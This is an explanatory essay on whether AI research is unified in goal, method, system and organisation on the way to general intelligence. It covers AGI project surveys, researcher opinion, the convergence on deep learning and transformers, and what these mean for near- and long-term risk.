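# How unified AI research toward general intelligence is, and what that means for risk

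## What would it mean for AI research to be unified?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the attempt to build machines that do what otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a letter, planning a route or proving a theorem. It has had two goals from the start, narrow AI and general AI, according to *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* (2021), from Stanford University's long-running AI100 study of the field. Narrow AI means systems that excel at a specific task. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a system or group of systems that can do most cognitive work at human level or above, though definitions vary.

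People disagree about how close anyone is to general AI, partly because they disagree about how unified the field is. Some see AI research as many unrelated projects, such as reading X-rays, routing delivery vans and predicting the shapes of proteins. They conclude that nobody is about to build general AI and that there is little to fear. Others see a few companies whose stated aim is general AI and who are scaling one method to reach it, by giving the same kind of program ever more data and computing power.

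"Many unrelated projects" and "a few companies scaling one method" can both be accurate, because the first describes the whole field, counted by researchers or papers, and the second describes a handful of rich organisations and the technique they use. If 95 of every 100 laboratories worked on crop disease and traffic lights, the other five could still be building general AI. The variety of projects therefore doesn't show that nobody is about to build it. The fact that a few companies share an aim and a technique also doesn't show that the technique will achieve that aim.

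A description of AI research from 2021 is a poor guide to the field now. The picture of scattered projects had good support then. The AI100 panel classed all the leading applications of the day as narrow, and it described several separate families of method behind the field's recent work: learning from examples that people had labelled, learning from rewards, and learning a concept by generating a small computer program for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, is entirely about "general-purpose AI", meaning models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks. "General-purpose" is a weaker term than "general", since it requires variety but not human-level ability at most cognitive work.

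### Four senses of unity

Research has unity of goal when the people doing it aim at the same thing. Google, for instance, advertises an interview with Demis Hassabis, who heads its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, by promising a new test for "driving the industry closer to" AGI. A hospital group that trains a program to spot tumours has no such aim, even if it uses some of the same software.

Research is unified in method when people work in the same way. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), practically all of today's language models, the programs behind chatbots, use the same design, called the transformer.

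Unity of system concerns whether research produces one system or many. GPT-5, for example, is a single model that processes text, images and audio, though a developer could have built a separate program for each. The count depends on what counts as one system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. General capability might also arise from many narrower agents working together, which Tomašev and colleagues call Patchwork AGI.

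Unity of organisation depends on how many independent bodies build AI systems. The same report names language systems from a dozen developers, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Tencent, Mistral and LG. This is far from a single project, although developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps most would-be builders out.

### The method in question

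General-purpose AI models are neural networks, which are programs made of layers of small units loosely inspired by nerve cells. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, puts the sum through a simple function and passes the result on. During training, a computer sets the weights by running examples through the network, measuring how wrong the output is, and shifting the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After a very large number of these steps, the network may be able to recognise a face or continue a sentence. The weights and similar learned numbers are called the network's parameters.

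The transformer is a type of neural network. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) recounts that a team at Google invented it in 2017 because the networks then used for machine translation were hard to train. Those networks had to process a sentence one word at a time. A transformer can process the words of a text in parallel, which also made it practical to train much larger networks. It uses a mechanism called attention to calculate how much each word matters to each of the others, so in "the dog that chased the cats was tired" it can connect "was" directly to "dog", even though "cats" is nearer.

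A large language model is a neural network with many parameters, hence "large". Developers train it on a great deal of text, typically to predict the next word. In AI100's example, a good model considers "book" or "article" more probable than "coffee" after "I really enjoyed reading your". Because the text itself supplies the right answer, no one has to label it, and much of the internet can serve as training material.

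The first and most expensive stage of training is pretraining, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine this base model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results and penalises it for bad ones. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly in this way, with winning as its reward. Around 2022, OpenAI researchers built a model that predicts how people would rate an answer, and used its predictions as the reward for one of the company's GPT language models. In mathematics and programming the reward can be simpler, because a computer can often check whether the answer is right.

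Scaling means improving models mainly by using more computing power, data and parameters. The gains have been regular enough for researchers to write them down as scaling laws, of which a common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next word, N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training data. Researchers estimate the constants from earlier training runs. More parameters shrink the middle term (if α were 0.3, ten times as many would halve it), more data shrinks the last one, and E stays the same however large the model grows. The computing power required rises roughly with N times D.

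*AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) attributes much of the recent investment in AI and data centres to scaling laws, which give investors confidence that a bigger model will be a better one. It adds that there is little theoretical understanding of where the laws come from or what their exponents mean. *Quantifying construct validity* attributes the investment to "faith in their predictive power". "Faith" seems a fair word, because the formula predicts a model's error at guessing words, not whether the model can run a laboratory or a business.

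Developers use benchmarks to test what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, such as a collection of graduate-level science questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", because performance on these tests often overstates how useful a system is in practice. According to the report, more of the progress since January 2025 has come from the later stages of training and from extra computing power at the moment of use, which lets a model work through intermediate steps before it answers. "Scaling" in 2026 therefore includes these methods as well as larger pretraining runs.

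### How the senses come apart

Companies can compete fiercely and still use the same methods, so competition between them is not evidence that they are trying different approaches. Google introduced the transformer, OpenAI built its GPT models on it, and when OpenAI added reinforcement learning from human ratings, other developers of language models followed.

One company can also pursue several lines of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts general-purpose AI into six types, and Google has an entry under every one, including the language model Gemini 3 Pro, the video generator Veo 3 and AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. Google is also developing Genie 3, a "world model", or network that simulates an environment. In an interview transcribed in Versolexis' *The future of intelligence*, Hassabis said the company put about 50% of its effort into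 scaling and 50% into innovation, and bet that AGI would need both. The split is a chief executive's rough estimate, but it suggests that at least one leading company is doing more than enlarging a single model.

A list of products can make methods look more varied than they are, though. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) point out in *Should attention be all we need?* that AlphaFold, which its developers trained for a single prediction problem, is a transformer. Protein research and chatbots therefore use closely related techniques, even though their goals look unrelated. Fishman and Hancox-Li see this overlap as part of the latest of two waves of convergence in machine learning. The image of AI research as scattered projects is weakest here, because an improvement to the shared technique may help projects that have nothing else in common.

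A general method can also produce a narrow system. AlphaGo's successors needed far less human guidance about the game, and the AI100 panel observed that the methodology for producing the player was general "but the Go player was not".

Fishman and Hancox-Li describe an argument, common among optimists, that a shared method suggests general AI is near. If one general-purpose approach works on every narrow task researchers try, perhaps it will also lead to general intelligence. Another argument is that artificial neural networks can be intelligent because the brain shows that networks of neurons can be. They consider this inference unwarranted so far. Engineers chose their designs because they worked, and the transformer, which came out of attempts to improve translation, had no biological inspiration. Since they wrote in 2022, the range of tasks a single model can do has grown a great deal,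 which strengthens the first argument but leaves the second about as strong as before.

### Research programmes and paradigms

One term philosophers of science use for unified work is "research programme". Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) defined it as a sequence of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims. When a prediction fails, scientists protect this core by adjusting the auxiliary assumptions around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that a programme is progressive as long as it yields new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating otherwise. More loosely, the term covers any body of work with a common aim, common core assumptions and agreed ways of judging progress.

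Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) used "paradigm" to mean the set of commitments that a scientific community shares and, more narrowly, the model achievement on which its members pattern their own work. A paradigm supplies puzzles and the tools for solving them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, before a field has a paradigm, competing schools spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals.

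One plausible hard core for AI research is the claim that general ability comes from training large networks with more data and computing power. A researcher who believes this can blame a disappointing model on poor data or a badly chosen reward and keep the claim. Scaling laws give the programme predictions that can fail, which counts in its favour by Lakatos's standard, though these predictions are mostly about error rates. Because both philosophers were writing about how scientists think and work, their terms help describe how unified the field is in goal and method, but hardly help with how many systems result or how many companies own them.

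### Two meanings of "near-term"

Near-term risk is the chance of serious harm from AI within about five years of October 2026, that is, by late 2031. Long-term risk is the chance of serious harm from AI over several decades, to the middle of the century and beyond. The longer period includes the shorter one, so long-term risk is at least as high as near-term risk.

Many writers instead use "near-term" for issues that existing AI systems raise, such as biased algorithms or loss of privacy, whenever the harm occurs, and "long-term" for issues that would come with much more advanced AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that this usage combines four distinctions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme. This causes trouble because an issue can be near-term in one sense and long-term in another. An unfair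 algorithm already in use could entrench inequality for generations, which makes it near-term by capability and long-term by impact. A disaster in 2029 involving general AI would be near-term by date, but many people who study AI ethics would call it "long-term".

Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example of two sides talking past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon.

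### Which unity matters for which risk

The goals and methods of AI research mostly determine when general AI arrives, and therefore whether its dangers fall within the next five years or only within the longer period. If many well-funded groups share a goal and a method, each can build on what the others publish, which could make general AI arrive sooner. However, a single flaw in the shared method could delay all of them.

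How AI systems fail depends more on whether developers share methods and whether people rely on the same system. Models built in similar ways may make the same mistakes on the same cases. If everyone relied on one system, they would have no alternative when it failed.

Who can stop AI research depends on how it is organised. A sole developer could decide alone whether to halt the work. If there are a dozen developers, the other eleven may carry on after one halts.

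## Do AI researchers share the goal of building general intelligence?

Most AI researchers probably don't aim to build general AI, but several of the companies that make the most capable systems say they do. The goal is as old as the field. In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, based on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. The workshop took place in 1956 and gave the field its name.

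Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum write in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020) that general AI was at first a primary goal of AI research, but that technical difficulty led most of the field to narrower work with more immediate uses. In the 1980s, for example, companies invested heavily in expert systems, which apply rules supplied by specialists in one subject. That boom ended in an "AI winter", when funding fell sharply, which probably discouraged researchers from promising anything more ambitious.

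In the 2000s a small community adopted the name "artificial general intelligence" for the older ambition. It set up its own society, journal and conferences, and by 2009 some of its members were holding workshops to plan a route to human-level AI. Its December 2012 meeting in Oxford drew 111 people, including a few who came only for a companion meeting on risks. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey of several groups including this one, describes the participants as committed to the view that AI research should return from technical details to general intelligence.

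Companies with far more money now have the same aim. Shane Legg, who had worked on a mathematical definition of "universal intelligence", co-founded DeepMind in 2010. OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI refers to systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". By 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all had the stated goal of building AGI, according to *New Survey* from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

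### Counting the projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, has twice tried to list every AGI project in the world. It found 45 projects in 30 countries in 2017, and 72 in 37 countries in 2020. Nearly all of the increase came from better searching. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues added a database of companies, a site where programmers share code, and suggestions from readers. Using the wider search, they found 70 projects for 2017. Of those, 57 were still active in 2020, and 15 new ones had appeared.

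Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project if it showed recent signs of activity and they judged that it was working towards AGI. It didn't have to use the term if its work might become AGI or contribute to it. They left out projects that made only supporting technology, such as hardware or safety mechanisms, and some AI groups at major technology companies whose work they considered narrow. They kept a separate list of projects that said they focused on AGI but showed little other sign of working on it. Because they relied on public information and searched mainly in English, they treated their count of 72 projects as a lower bound. They acknowledged that other researchers might draw the boundary elsewhere.

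Most of the 72 projects were small or medium-sized, and the largest had over 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, the last two being academic projects in Lausanne that were trying to simulate brains. Because the projects differed so much in size, counting them reveals little about where the work happens. For example, if 68 projects had five people each and the other four had 500 each, those four would employ 85% of the staff.

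Even staff numbers were a poor guide to which projects would matter. Fitzgerald and colleagues had warned that a project's size might be a misleading proxy for its capacity to build AGI. DeepMind and OpenAI later built leading general-purpose systems, while the two Lausanne projects did not. Anthropic isn't on the list because it started only in 2021.

The survey also dates from a time when writers on AI policy could worry that anyone with enough talent and "modest computing resources" might develop AGI. Most of the small projects on the list would have little chance of building a leading system at today's costs, so the survey is better evidence of who wanted to build AGI in 2020 than of who could build it in 2026.

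AGI projects differed in their goals. More than half had a stated goal of benefiting humanity, and the next most common goal was to advance knowledge. Companies tended to give the first goal and universities the second. Few projects listed profit as a goal, though many planned to sell AGI as a product, and Fitzgerald and colleagues caution that a company may seek profit without announcing it. They found no large government project.

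### What researchers told the AAAI

Evidence about researchers outside these projects comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society. In March 2025 it published a report on the future of AI research, in which a panel of 24 experienced researchers and other contributors covered 17 topics. The society also ran a survey, which 475 people answered. Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America.

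Two of the survey's results attracted most of the attention. Teun van der Weij reported in a short post that 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. The Decoder took its headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, from the finding that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

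Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the second figure as 76% of all 475 researchers. Fewer people probably answered the question, because respondents chose which topics to cover. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems with a physical body). If the questions on AGI drew a similar share, between about 150 and 260 people answered them. That is enough to show that scepticism was common among those who answered, but too few to give a precise figure for the whole field. People who choose to answer questions about AGI may also be unusually keen on it or unusually tired of the subject.

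A researcher can want both an acceptable balance of risk and benefit and the direct pursuit of AGI, so it is odd to make them alternatives. An engineer at OpenAI who wants to build AGI safely could honestly pick the first option. The 77% who chose it therefore include people who don't care about AGI, people who oppose it, and people who want it but put safety first. The 23% who chose direct pursuit are still a large minority. In a field of 100,000 researchers, the same share would be 23,000 people, about 200 times the attendance at Oxford in 2012.

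Other answers suggest that respondents didn't see general and specialised work as competing goals. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 47% thought it essential for AI research to focus on human-level reasoning, and another 41.6% thought it valuable. The figures for reasoning in particular domains were similar, at 42.8% and 49.6%. Human-level reasoning is a large part of general intelligence, though not all of it, and the great majority of these researchers wanted the field to work on it.

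The Decoder also reported that 70% of respondents opposed halting research until safety mechanisms exist, and that 82% wanted any AGI developed by private companies to be under public control. Most respondents evidently didn't want to stop the research, even though they put other things before AGI.

The 76% figure concerns a method, so it is weak evidence of what researchers want. It is also weaker evidence about how likely AGI is than the headlines suggested. IBM's *Beyond big models* contrasted the survey with the views of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who suggest that scaling neural networks could bring AGI within reach. Yet Hassabis is betting on innovation as well as scaling, so he might also have answered "unlikely" if the question was whether scaling alone would be enough.

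Researchers can expect AGI to arrive some day and still doubt the current route to it. In another survey of AI researchers, reported by Tech Brew (2025), 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. The 51% is more striking because "inevitably" is a strong word, though the question didn't cover timing.

Respondents to the AAAI survey answered by early 2025. "Scaling" now covers more than larger pretraining runs, so any respondents who had only those in mind were judging a narrower method than the one companies now use. Some of the sceptics may have changed their minds since, and others may consider the newer methods just as inadequate, but we can't tell from the survey which group is larger.

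### The case against AGI as a common goal

Some researchers think the field would be better off without AGI as its goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that this goal leads to worse science and worse decisions about what to build. Leif Hancox-Li, one of the paper's sixteen authors, also co-wrote the earlier account of convergence in machine learning.

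One criticism of the term "AGI" is that it creates an illusion of agreement, because people who say they are working towards it may have different things in mind. OpenAI's definition concerns economically valuable work, while GovAI's concerns a wide range of cognitive tasks. A system that could do the work of accountants and lawyers but couldn't control a robot might satisfy GovAI's definition and fail OpenAI's, since much paid work is manual. Mitchell (2024) makes a similar criticism in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, noting that technology companies and governments are making important decisions based on what they think AGI will entail.

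A vague goal also makes claims of progress hard to refute. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of researchers who trained a model to link specific objects with their wider visual context and called this evidence of "imagination". No experiment can show that the model lacks imagination unless someone first defines the term and specifies what result would count against the claim. "Generality" has the same problem. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of the word in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle and its performance on material it has not seen before.

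*Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research* argues that AGI owes much of its appeal to money and luck, a problem it calls the "goal lottery". Neural networks revived in the 2010s partly because chips that could do many calculations in parallel had become available. Researchers chase high benchmark scores because they bring reputation and funding, even where the scores are a poor guide to usefulness. According to the paper, defining AGI in terms of economic value lets commercial incentives decide what science should aim at.

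The AAAI survey provides some support for this. The report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks chaired, covers questions about hype that 36% of respondents answered. Of those who answered, 74% agreed that hype drives the directions of AI research. The chapter warns that these respondents were self-selected, and people who dislike hype were probably more likely to answer. Still, if those who agreed are even partly right, researchers who don't share the goal of AGI may end up working towards it because that is where the attention and funding are.

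Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also worry about "generality debt", their term for the decisions researchers postpone because a tool is supposed to be able to do anything. The term is an analogy with the extra work programmers create for themselves by taking shortcuts. A hospital, for instance, might buy a general chatbot without deciding whether it should summarise notes or advise on doses, and so never test it properly for either. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object to a narrow group of people setting goals for everyone else, and to treating the definition of intelligence as purely technical, because it involves judgements about which abilities are worth having.

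They recommend that researchers pursue several specific goals by several approaches, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. If the field must have one unifying goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This goal has the right priorities, but it is hardly more precise than AGI. Most of the projects Fitzgerald and colleagues found in 2020 already claimed to be benefiting humanity, so nearly any AGI developer could adopt it without changing its plans.

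A February 2026 proposal offers "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as an alternative to AGI, but changing the name may not change much of the work. A system that could adapt to most cognitive tasks and outperform people at them would still count as general AI under the broad definition.

One reply to the complaint about definitions is that researchers' work can converge even if they define general intelligence differently. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that "health", like "intelligence", involves value judgements. Yet two doctors who define health differently can still run the same vaccine trial. Similarly, a company that wants to automate paid work and one that wants to match human thinking would both want a model that writes better programs, makes fewer mistakes and can work for longer without help. They would buy similar chips, hire people with similar skills and test their models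 on the same benchmarks.

The goal lottery argument strengthens this reply. If chips, funding and benchmarks push researchers in one direction, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue, the field can converge even if researchers don't agree on a goal. Their argument gives good reason to doubt that AGI is a well-chosen goal, but little support for the idea that disagreement about the goal will prevent this convergence.

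Definitions of AGI matter more when someone has to decide whether a developer has reached it, for example under a law or contract. They could also matter more as systems improve. Once models can do most office work, a company that cares about economic value might turn to robots, while one that cares about scientific discovery might not. But a system's abilities matter more than its label when estimating risk. A model that can break into a power company's computers is dangerous whether or not people agree that it is AGI.

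### Does the majority's aim matter?

A minority of AI researchers can build AGI even if most don't aim at it, so the majority's lack of interest doesn't show that AGI is not being built. The variety of AI projects doesn't show this either, for the same reason. In their book on AI hype, which Brooks's chapter cites, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the word "AI" to "vehicle" in a language that has no other noun for bicycles, container ships and rockets. Speakers of that language could truthfully say "most people who build vehicles have no interest in space" while a few companies were building rockets.

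Computing power and money are better indicators of who could build AGI than the number of researchers. The AAAI's report acknowledges that the scale and cost of the leading models keep universities from developing them, and that more and more researchers work in companies, where they can get the hardware. Two-thirds of the AAAI's respondents were academics, so the survey mostly measured opinion in the part of the field that doesn't build these models. The 19% in corporate research were about 90 people from companies of all kinds.

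Live Science reported that the generative AI industry, which makes systems that produce text, images and other content, raised $56 billion in venture capital in 2024. This figure is at best a rough guide to spending on AGI. It includes money for companies that only wanted to sell a product, such as an image generator. It also leaves out what Google and other established firms spent from their own revenue, because venture capital is investment in young companies. Still, it shows that investors were willing to put very large sums into the kind of technology that the AAAI's respondents doubted.

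Researchers can contribute to general AI without meaning to, as the inventors of the transformer did. Because methods across the field have converged, work by the majority who aren't trying to build general AI is probably still useful to the minority who are.

The majority's aims would matter more if building AGI required ideas that companies could not produce themselves. Then a shortage of researchers looking for those ideas could delay AGI, however many chips the companies owned. The history of neural networks gives this possibility some support. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe how the field neglected them for decades, for reasons that turned out to be mistaken, while industry committed itself to expert systems. If companies are making a similar mistake now, their spending may not be enough to build AGI. However, the same history is also a reason not to rely on majority opinion, since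 the majority was wrong about neural networks.

A company's stated aim is not strong evidence that it will succeed, or even that it is trying. Talk of AGI can attract investors and staff, and Fitzgerald and colleagues found plenty of projects that did little beyond announcing an interest in it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ from those projects because they have built some of the most capable general-purpose systems in the world. The AAAI's respondents may be right that scaling won't get these companies to AGI, but that is no reason to doubt that they are trying to build it.

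## How far have research methods converged, and why?

Most AI research now relies on neural networks, and much of it on a single design, the transformer. Until about 2012, several families of methods competed on roughly equal terms. Before the late 1980s, researchers belonged to rival schools that disagreed about what they were trying to build.

If researchers converged on neural networks because they work best, their agreement is some evidence that neural networks are the route to general AI. If they converged because suitable chips were already available and the jobs were good, there may be a better route that few people have tried.

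### From rival schools to one method

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) divide the history of AI research into three periods. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, read archives, and counted papers on five approaches in a set of 90,000 from leading conferences.

For three decades after the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the field had no common method. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote programs that imitated human problem-solving with rules of thumb. John McCarthy thought machines should reason by formal logic. Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many modules, each limited to one kind of problem. Frank Rosenblatt built an early neural network called the perceptron. They disagreed even about what made a theory good, so no result could show which of them was right. Their computers could handle only toy problems,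 such as moving virtual blocks. Methods that worked on these tended to fail on larger problems because the number of possibilities to check grew exponentially.

The schools could ignore each other because the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US military, gave the leading laboratories millions of dollars a year with few conditions. A history that DARPA commissioned describes managers who judged projects partly by how nervous the speakers looked. This funding largely stopped after expert systems disappointed their buyers in the 1980s.

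In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed a contest in speech recognition. Teams would write programs that could transcribe recordings they had not processed before, and the team whose program got the most words right would win the grant. Every team had to share its methods. The first contest, in 1987, matched a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon against a hidden Markov model from BBN Technologies. A hidden Markov model is a statistical program that learns from examples which sounds and words tend to follow one another. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN's model won narrowly, then won easily against a larger field a year later.

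This was the start of benchmarking in AI. It spread from speech to translation and computer vision, and a top score gradually became almost a requirement for publishing in the main machine learning venues. At first, though, benchmarking didn't lead researchers to converge on one method. In the 1990s and 2000s, they used decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks, which scored about equally well with the computers and data of the time. Each also had its own merits. For example, a person can read a decision tree as a series of simple questions, and support vector machines came with mathematical guarantees. This variety lasted for about 25 years under benchmarking, so benchmarks can't fully explain what followed.

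In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a contest to label objects in photographs from the ImageNet collection, with an error rate more than 10 percentage points below any rival's. AlexNet's design was nearly identical to that of LeNet, a network from 1989, but it had 60 million parameters to LeNet's 10,000, and its developers trained it on graphics chips with about 1.3 million labelled images. From 2013 the number of papers on deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) rose steeply. In Koch and Peterson's count, which covers 1993 to 2018, the number of papers on other approaches stayed roughly level, so those approaches lost most of their share of the field. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing one crop, which can be very productive at the expense of diversity.

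Fishman and Hancox-Li see two waves of unification within this last period. In the first, around 2015, deep learning displaced other methods in vision and language research. Researchers had designed separate processing steps for each problem, such as picking out the edges in a photograph, but a deep network could learn what to look for from the raw data. In the second, transformers displaced the different kinds of neural network that vision and language researchers had used. By 2022, transformers held the top five places on the largest image classification benchmark and led in speech recognition. People's expertise converged too, as vision researchers found they could easily read papers about language.

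AI research methods have converged in their basic approach, but they still differ greatly in the details. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, went back to LeNet, a neural network from 1989, and concluded that little had changed at the broadest level in 33 years. Engineers still stacked layers of artificial neurons and trained them by the same procedure, only on a larger scale. Nearly everyone in the field uses this method, but a program that writes by predicting the next word still works very differently from one that makes pictures by removing noise from a random image.

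### Why researchers follow the leading method

Koch and Peterson conclude that where publication depends on top scores, the safest career choice is to make small changes to whatever method already scores highest. For example, a doctoral student with a year to produce a paper will probably get a new top score if she adds a small improvement to the network that holds the current one. If she starts from a different method, her score will probably be lower, even if that method has more room to improve, and reviewers may reject her paper.

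The way researchers present results adds to this pressure. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which drew attention to methods that learned from little data. Tables that list only accuracy have largely replaced these graphs. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies that criticise benchmarks and finds that commercial and competitive pressures often lead people to put top scores ahead of wider social concerns. It mentions an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on the ARC-AGI benchmark, which is more than most university groups could afford to spend on a test result.

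Researchers who stuck to older methods also lost influence. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) followed the careers of more than 5,000 scientists who had been active in the top machine learning venues in the decade before the shift to deep learning. They measured how much each scientist's new work overlapped with their earlier work. Those who changed little tended to publish more, but after 2012 their work had less citation impact. Most scientists changed direction moderately, although average impact kept rising for those who moved further from their old subjects. This is a correlation, and citations partly measure fashion, although Bao and colleagues report that topic popularity doesn't fully explain the pattern. Either way, a young researcher who compared colleagues' citations would have had a good reason to take up deep learning.

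Hardware also affects which ideas succeed. The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" in 2020 for cases where an idea succeeds partly because it suits the available hardware, software and data. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) applies her idea to deep learning. Many of deep learning's key concepts date from the 1950s and 1980s, but researchers couldn't use them on a large scale until the 2010s. Graphics processing units (GPUs), parallel chips designed for video games, revived neural networks. Around 2007 Andrew Ng and his students showed that GPUs could make training much faster. According to Koch and Peterson, researchers working on other kinds of methods couldn't make as much use of the chips.

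Spiking neural networks are one approach that lost this lottery. Their units respond only to changes in their inputs, as nerve cells do, which makes the networks much more energy-efficient than ordinary artificial ones. People have proposed them since the 1990s, but Fishman and Hancox-Li report that these networks never became popular, largely because they are difficult to run on standard hardware. AI researchers might have favoured a different kind of network if the games industry had needed different chips.

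Once a method is ahead, investment improves it further. Google founded its Google Brain laboratory in 2011 and bought DeepMind in 2014, and Facebook opened its own laboratory in 2013. In 2022 the US government spent over $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion, according to Koch and Peterson. Companies also gave away software for building neural networks. Students who chose deep learning therefore found free tools, large public datasets and plenty of employers, while those who chose another method might have to write their own tools. Klinger and colleagues compare this to the QWERTY keyboard, a standard example of a design that people keep because so many others already use it.

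Predictability gives large companies another reason to stay with a method that works. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power guarantees some improvement, even if the gains get smaller, whereas nobody can predict when an intellectual breakthrough will happen. A manager who has to justify a budget will tend to prefer the guaranteed improvement.

Finally, people who believe in an alternative may gain little from continuing to work on it. Klinger and colleagues describe a 2011 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and preserving an inferior alternative. The researchers have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology, even when everyone would be better off if some of them preserved the alternative.

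An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a year's work on a neglected method has a 10% chance of producing something worth $100 million to society, but only after the main method stalls in 20 years. The expected benefit is $10 million. By then other people will have built on the work, so the researcher can expect to receive only 1% of that, or $100,000. A year's work on the main method is worth $2 million to society and $200,000 to the researcher. She will choose the main method, although the neglected one is worth five times as much to society. If all her colleagues face the same choice, nobody will be working on the neglected method when the main one stalls.

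Governments or investors can change this calculation by paying for alternatives directly, and a few start-ups do now have money to pursue them.

### Does deep learning simply work better?

A simpler explanation is that researchers switched to deep learning because it works better. Neural networks had gone out of fashion by the early 2000s because they were slow and awkward to train, so they weren't the safe choice in 2012. Bao and colleagues found that people who were already successful adapted more slowly, so established scientists didn't lead the move either. AlexNet won a public contest by a wide margin, and larger networks trained on more data kept winning afterwards.

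In 2017, two prize-winning researchers compared deep learning to alchemy because so few people understood why it worked. Yann LeCun, who designed LeNet, replied that keeping to methods with a good theory when others work better is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

Koch and Peterson argue instead that deep learning took over because it was uniquely able to benefit from large datasets and faster chips, not because of any major intellectual advance. But this ability is itself a merit, and a big one when data and chips are becoming more plentiful. The history they recount also suggests that benchmarks don't always protect the established method, since contests helped displace rule-based systems in the 1980s and support vector machines after 2012. A new method can evidently replace an old one if it already performs better, but a method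 that needs ten years of work to catch up may never get that time.

Deep learning won on predictive accuracy, in tasks that funders and companies had chosen, using the chips available at the time. It generally needs more data and electricity than the methods that were popular in the 2000s, and its decisions are harder to explain. A fair comparison would require spending as much on a rival method as companies have spent on deep learning, including the cost of specialized chips, and nobody has done that. The most plausible account is that deep learning won because it performed better, and that careers, chips and investment then made it much harder for other methods to compete.

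Fishman and Hancox-Li consider what any convergence implies about general AI by comparing it with unification in physics. Physicists have good reason to look for a few laws that cover many phenomena, because all matter consists of the same kinds of particle. AI researchers would have a similar reason to expect one kind of network to produce every kind of intelligence if artificial networks and brains worked in the same way. To test whether they do, Fishman and Hancox-Li use six features that the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1998 as the minimum for a biologically inspired network. Artificial networks had two of them then and have gained little since.

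They also note that an artificial neuron transforms only the total of its weighted inputs, f(Σ wᵢxᵢ), whereas a biological neuron first transforms each input separately, f(Σ wᵢgᵢ(xᵢ)). In many cases a programmer could copy this with a single line of code, but few do. The argument for unification in AI therefore depends on results, which are impressive but can't show that the same method will succeed at tasks nobody has tried.

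Unification helps improvements spread from one field to another, but Fishman and Hancox-Li warn that a method that suits one subject may suit another badly, and that researchers may stick with an approach because they started with it. They also worry that models will become harder to understand, that power will be concentrated in fewer hands, and that people will rely on fewer models for more purposes, so that many systems may share the same errors. They doubt that most philosophical arguments for unity in natural science apply to machine learning without extra assumptions.

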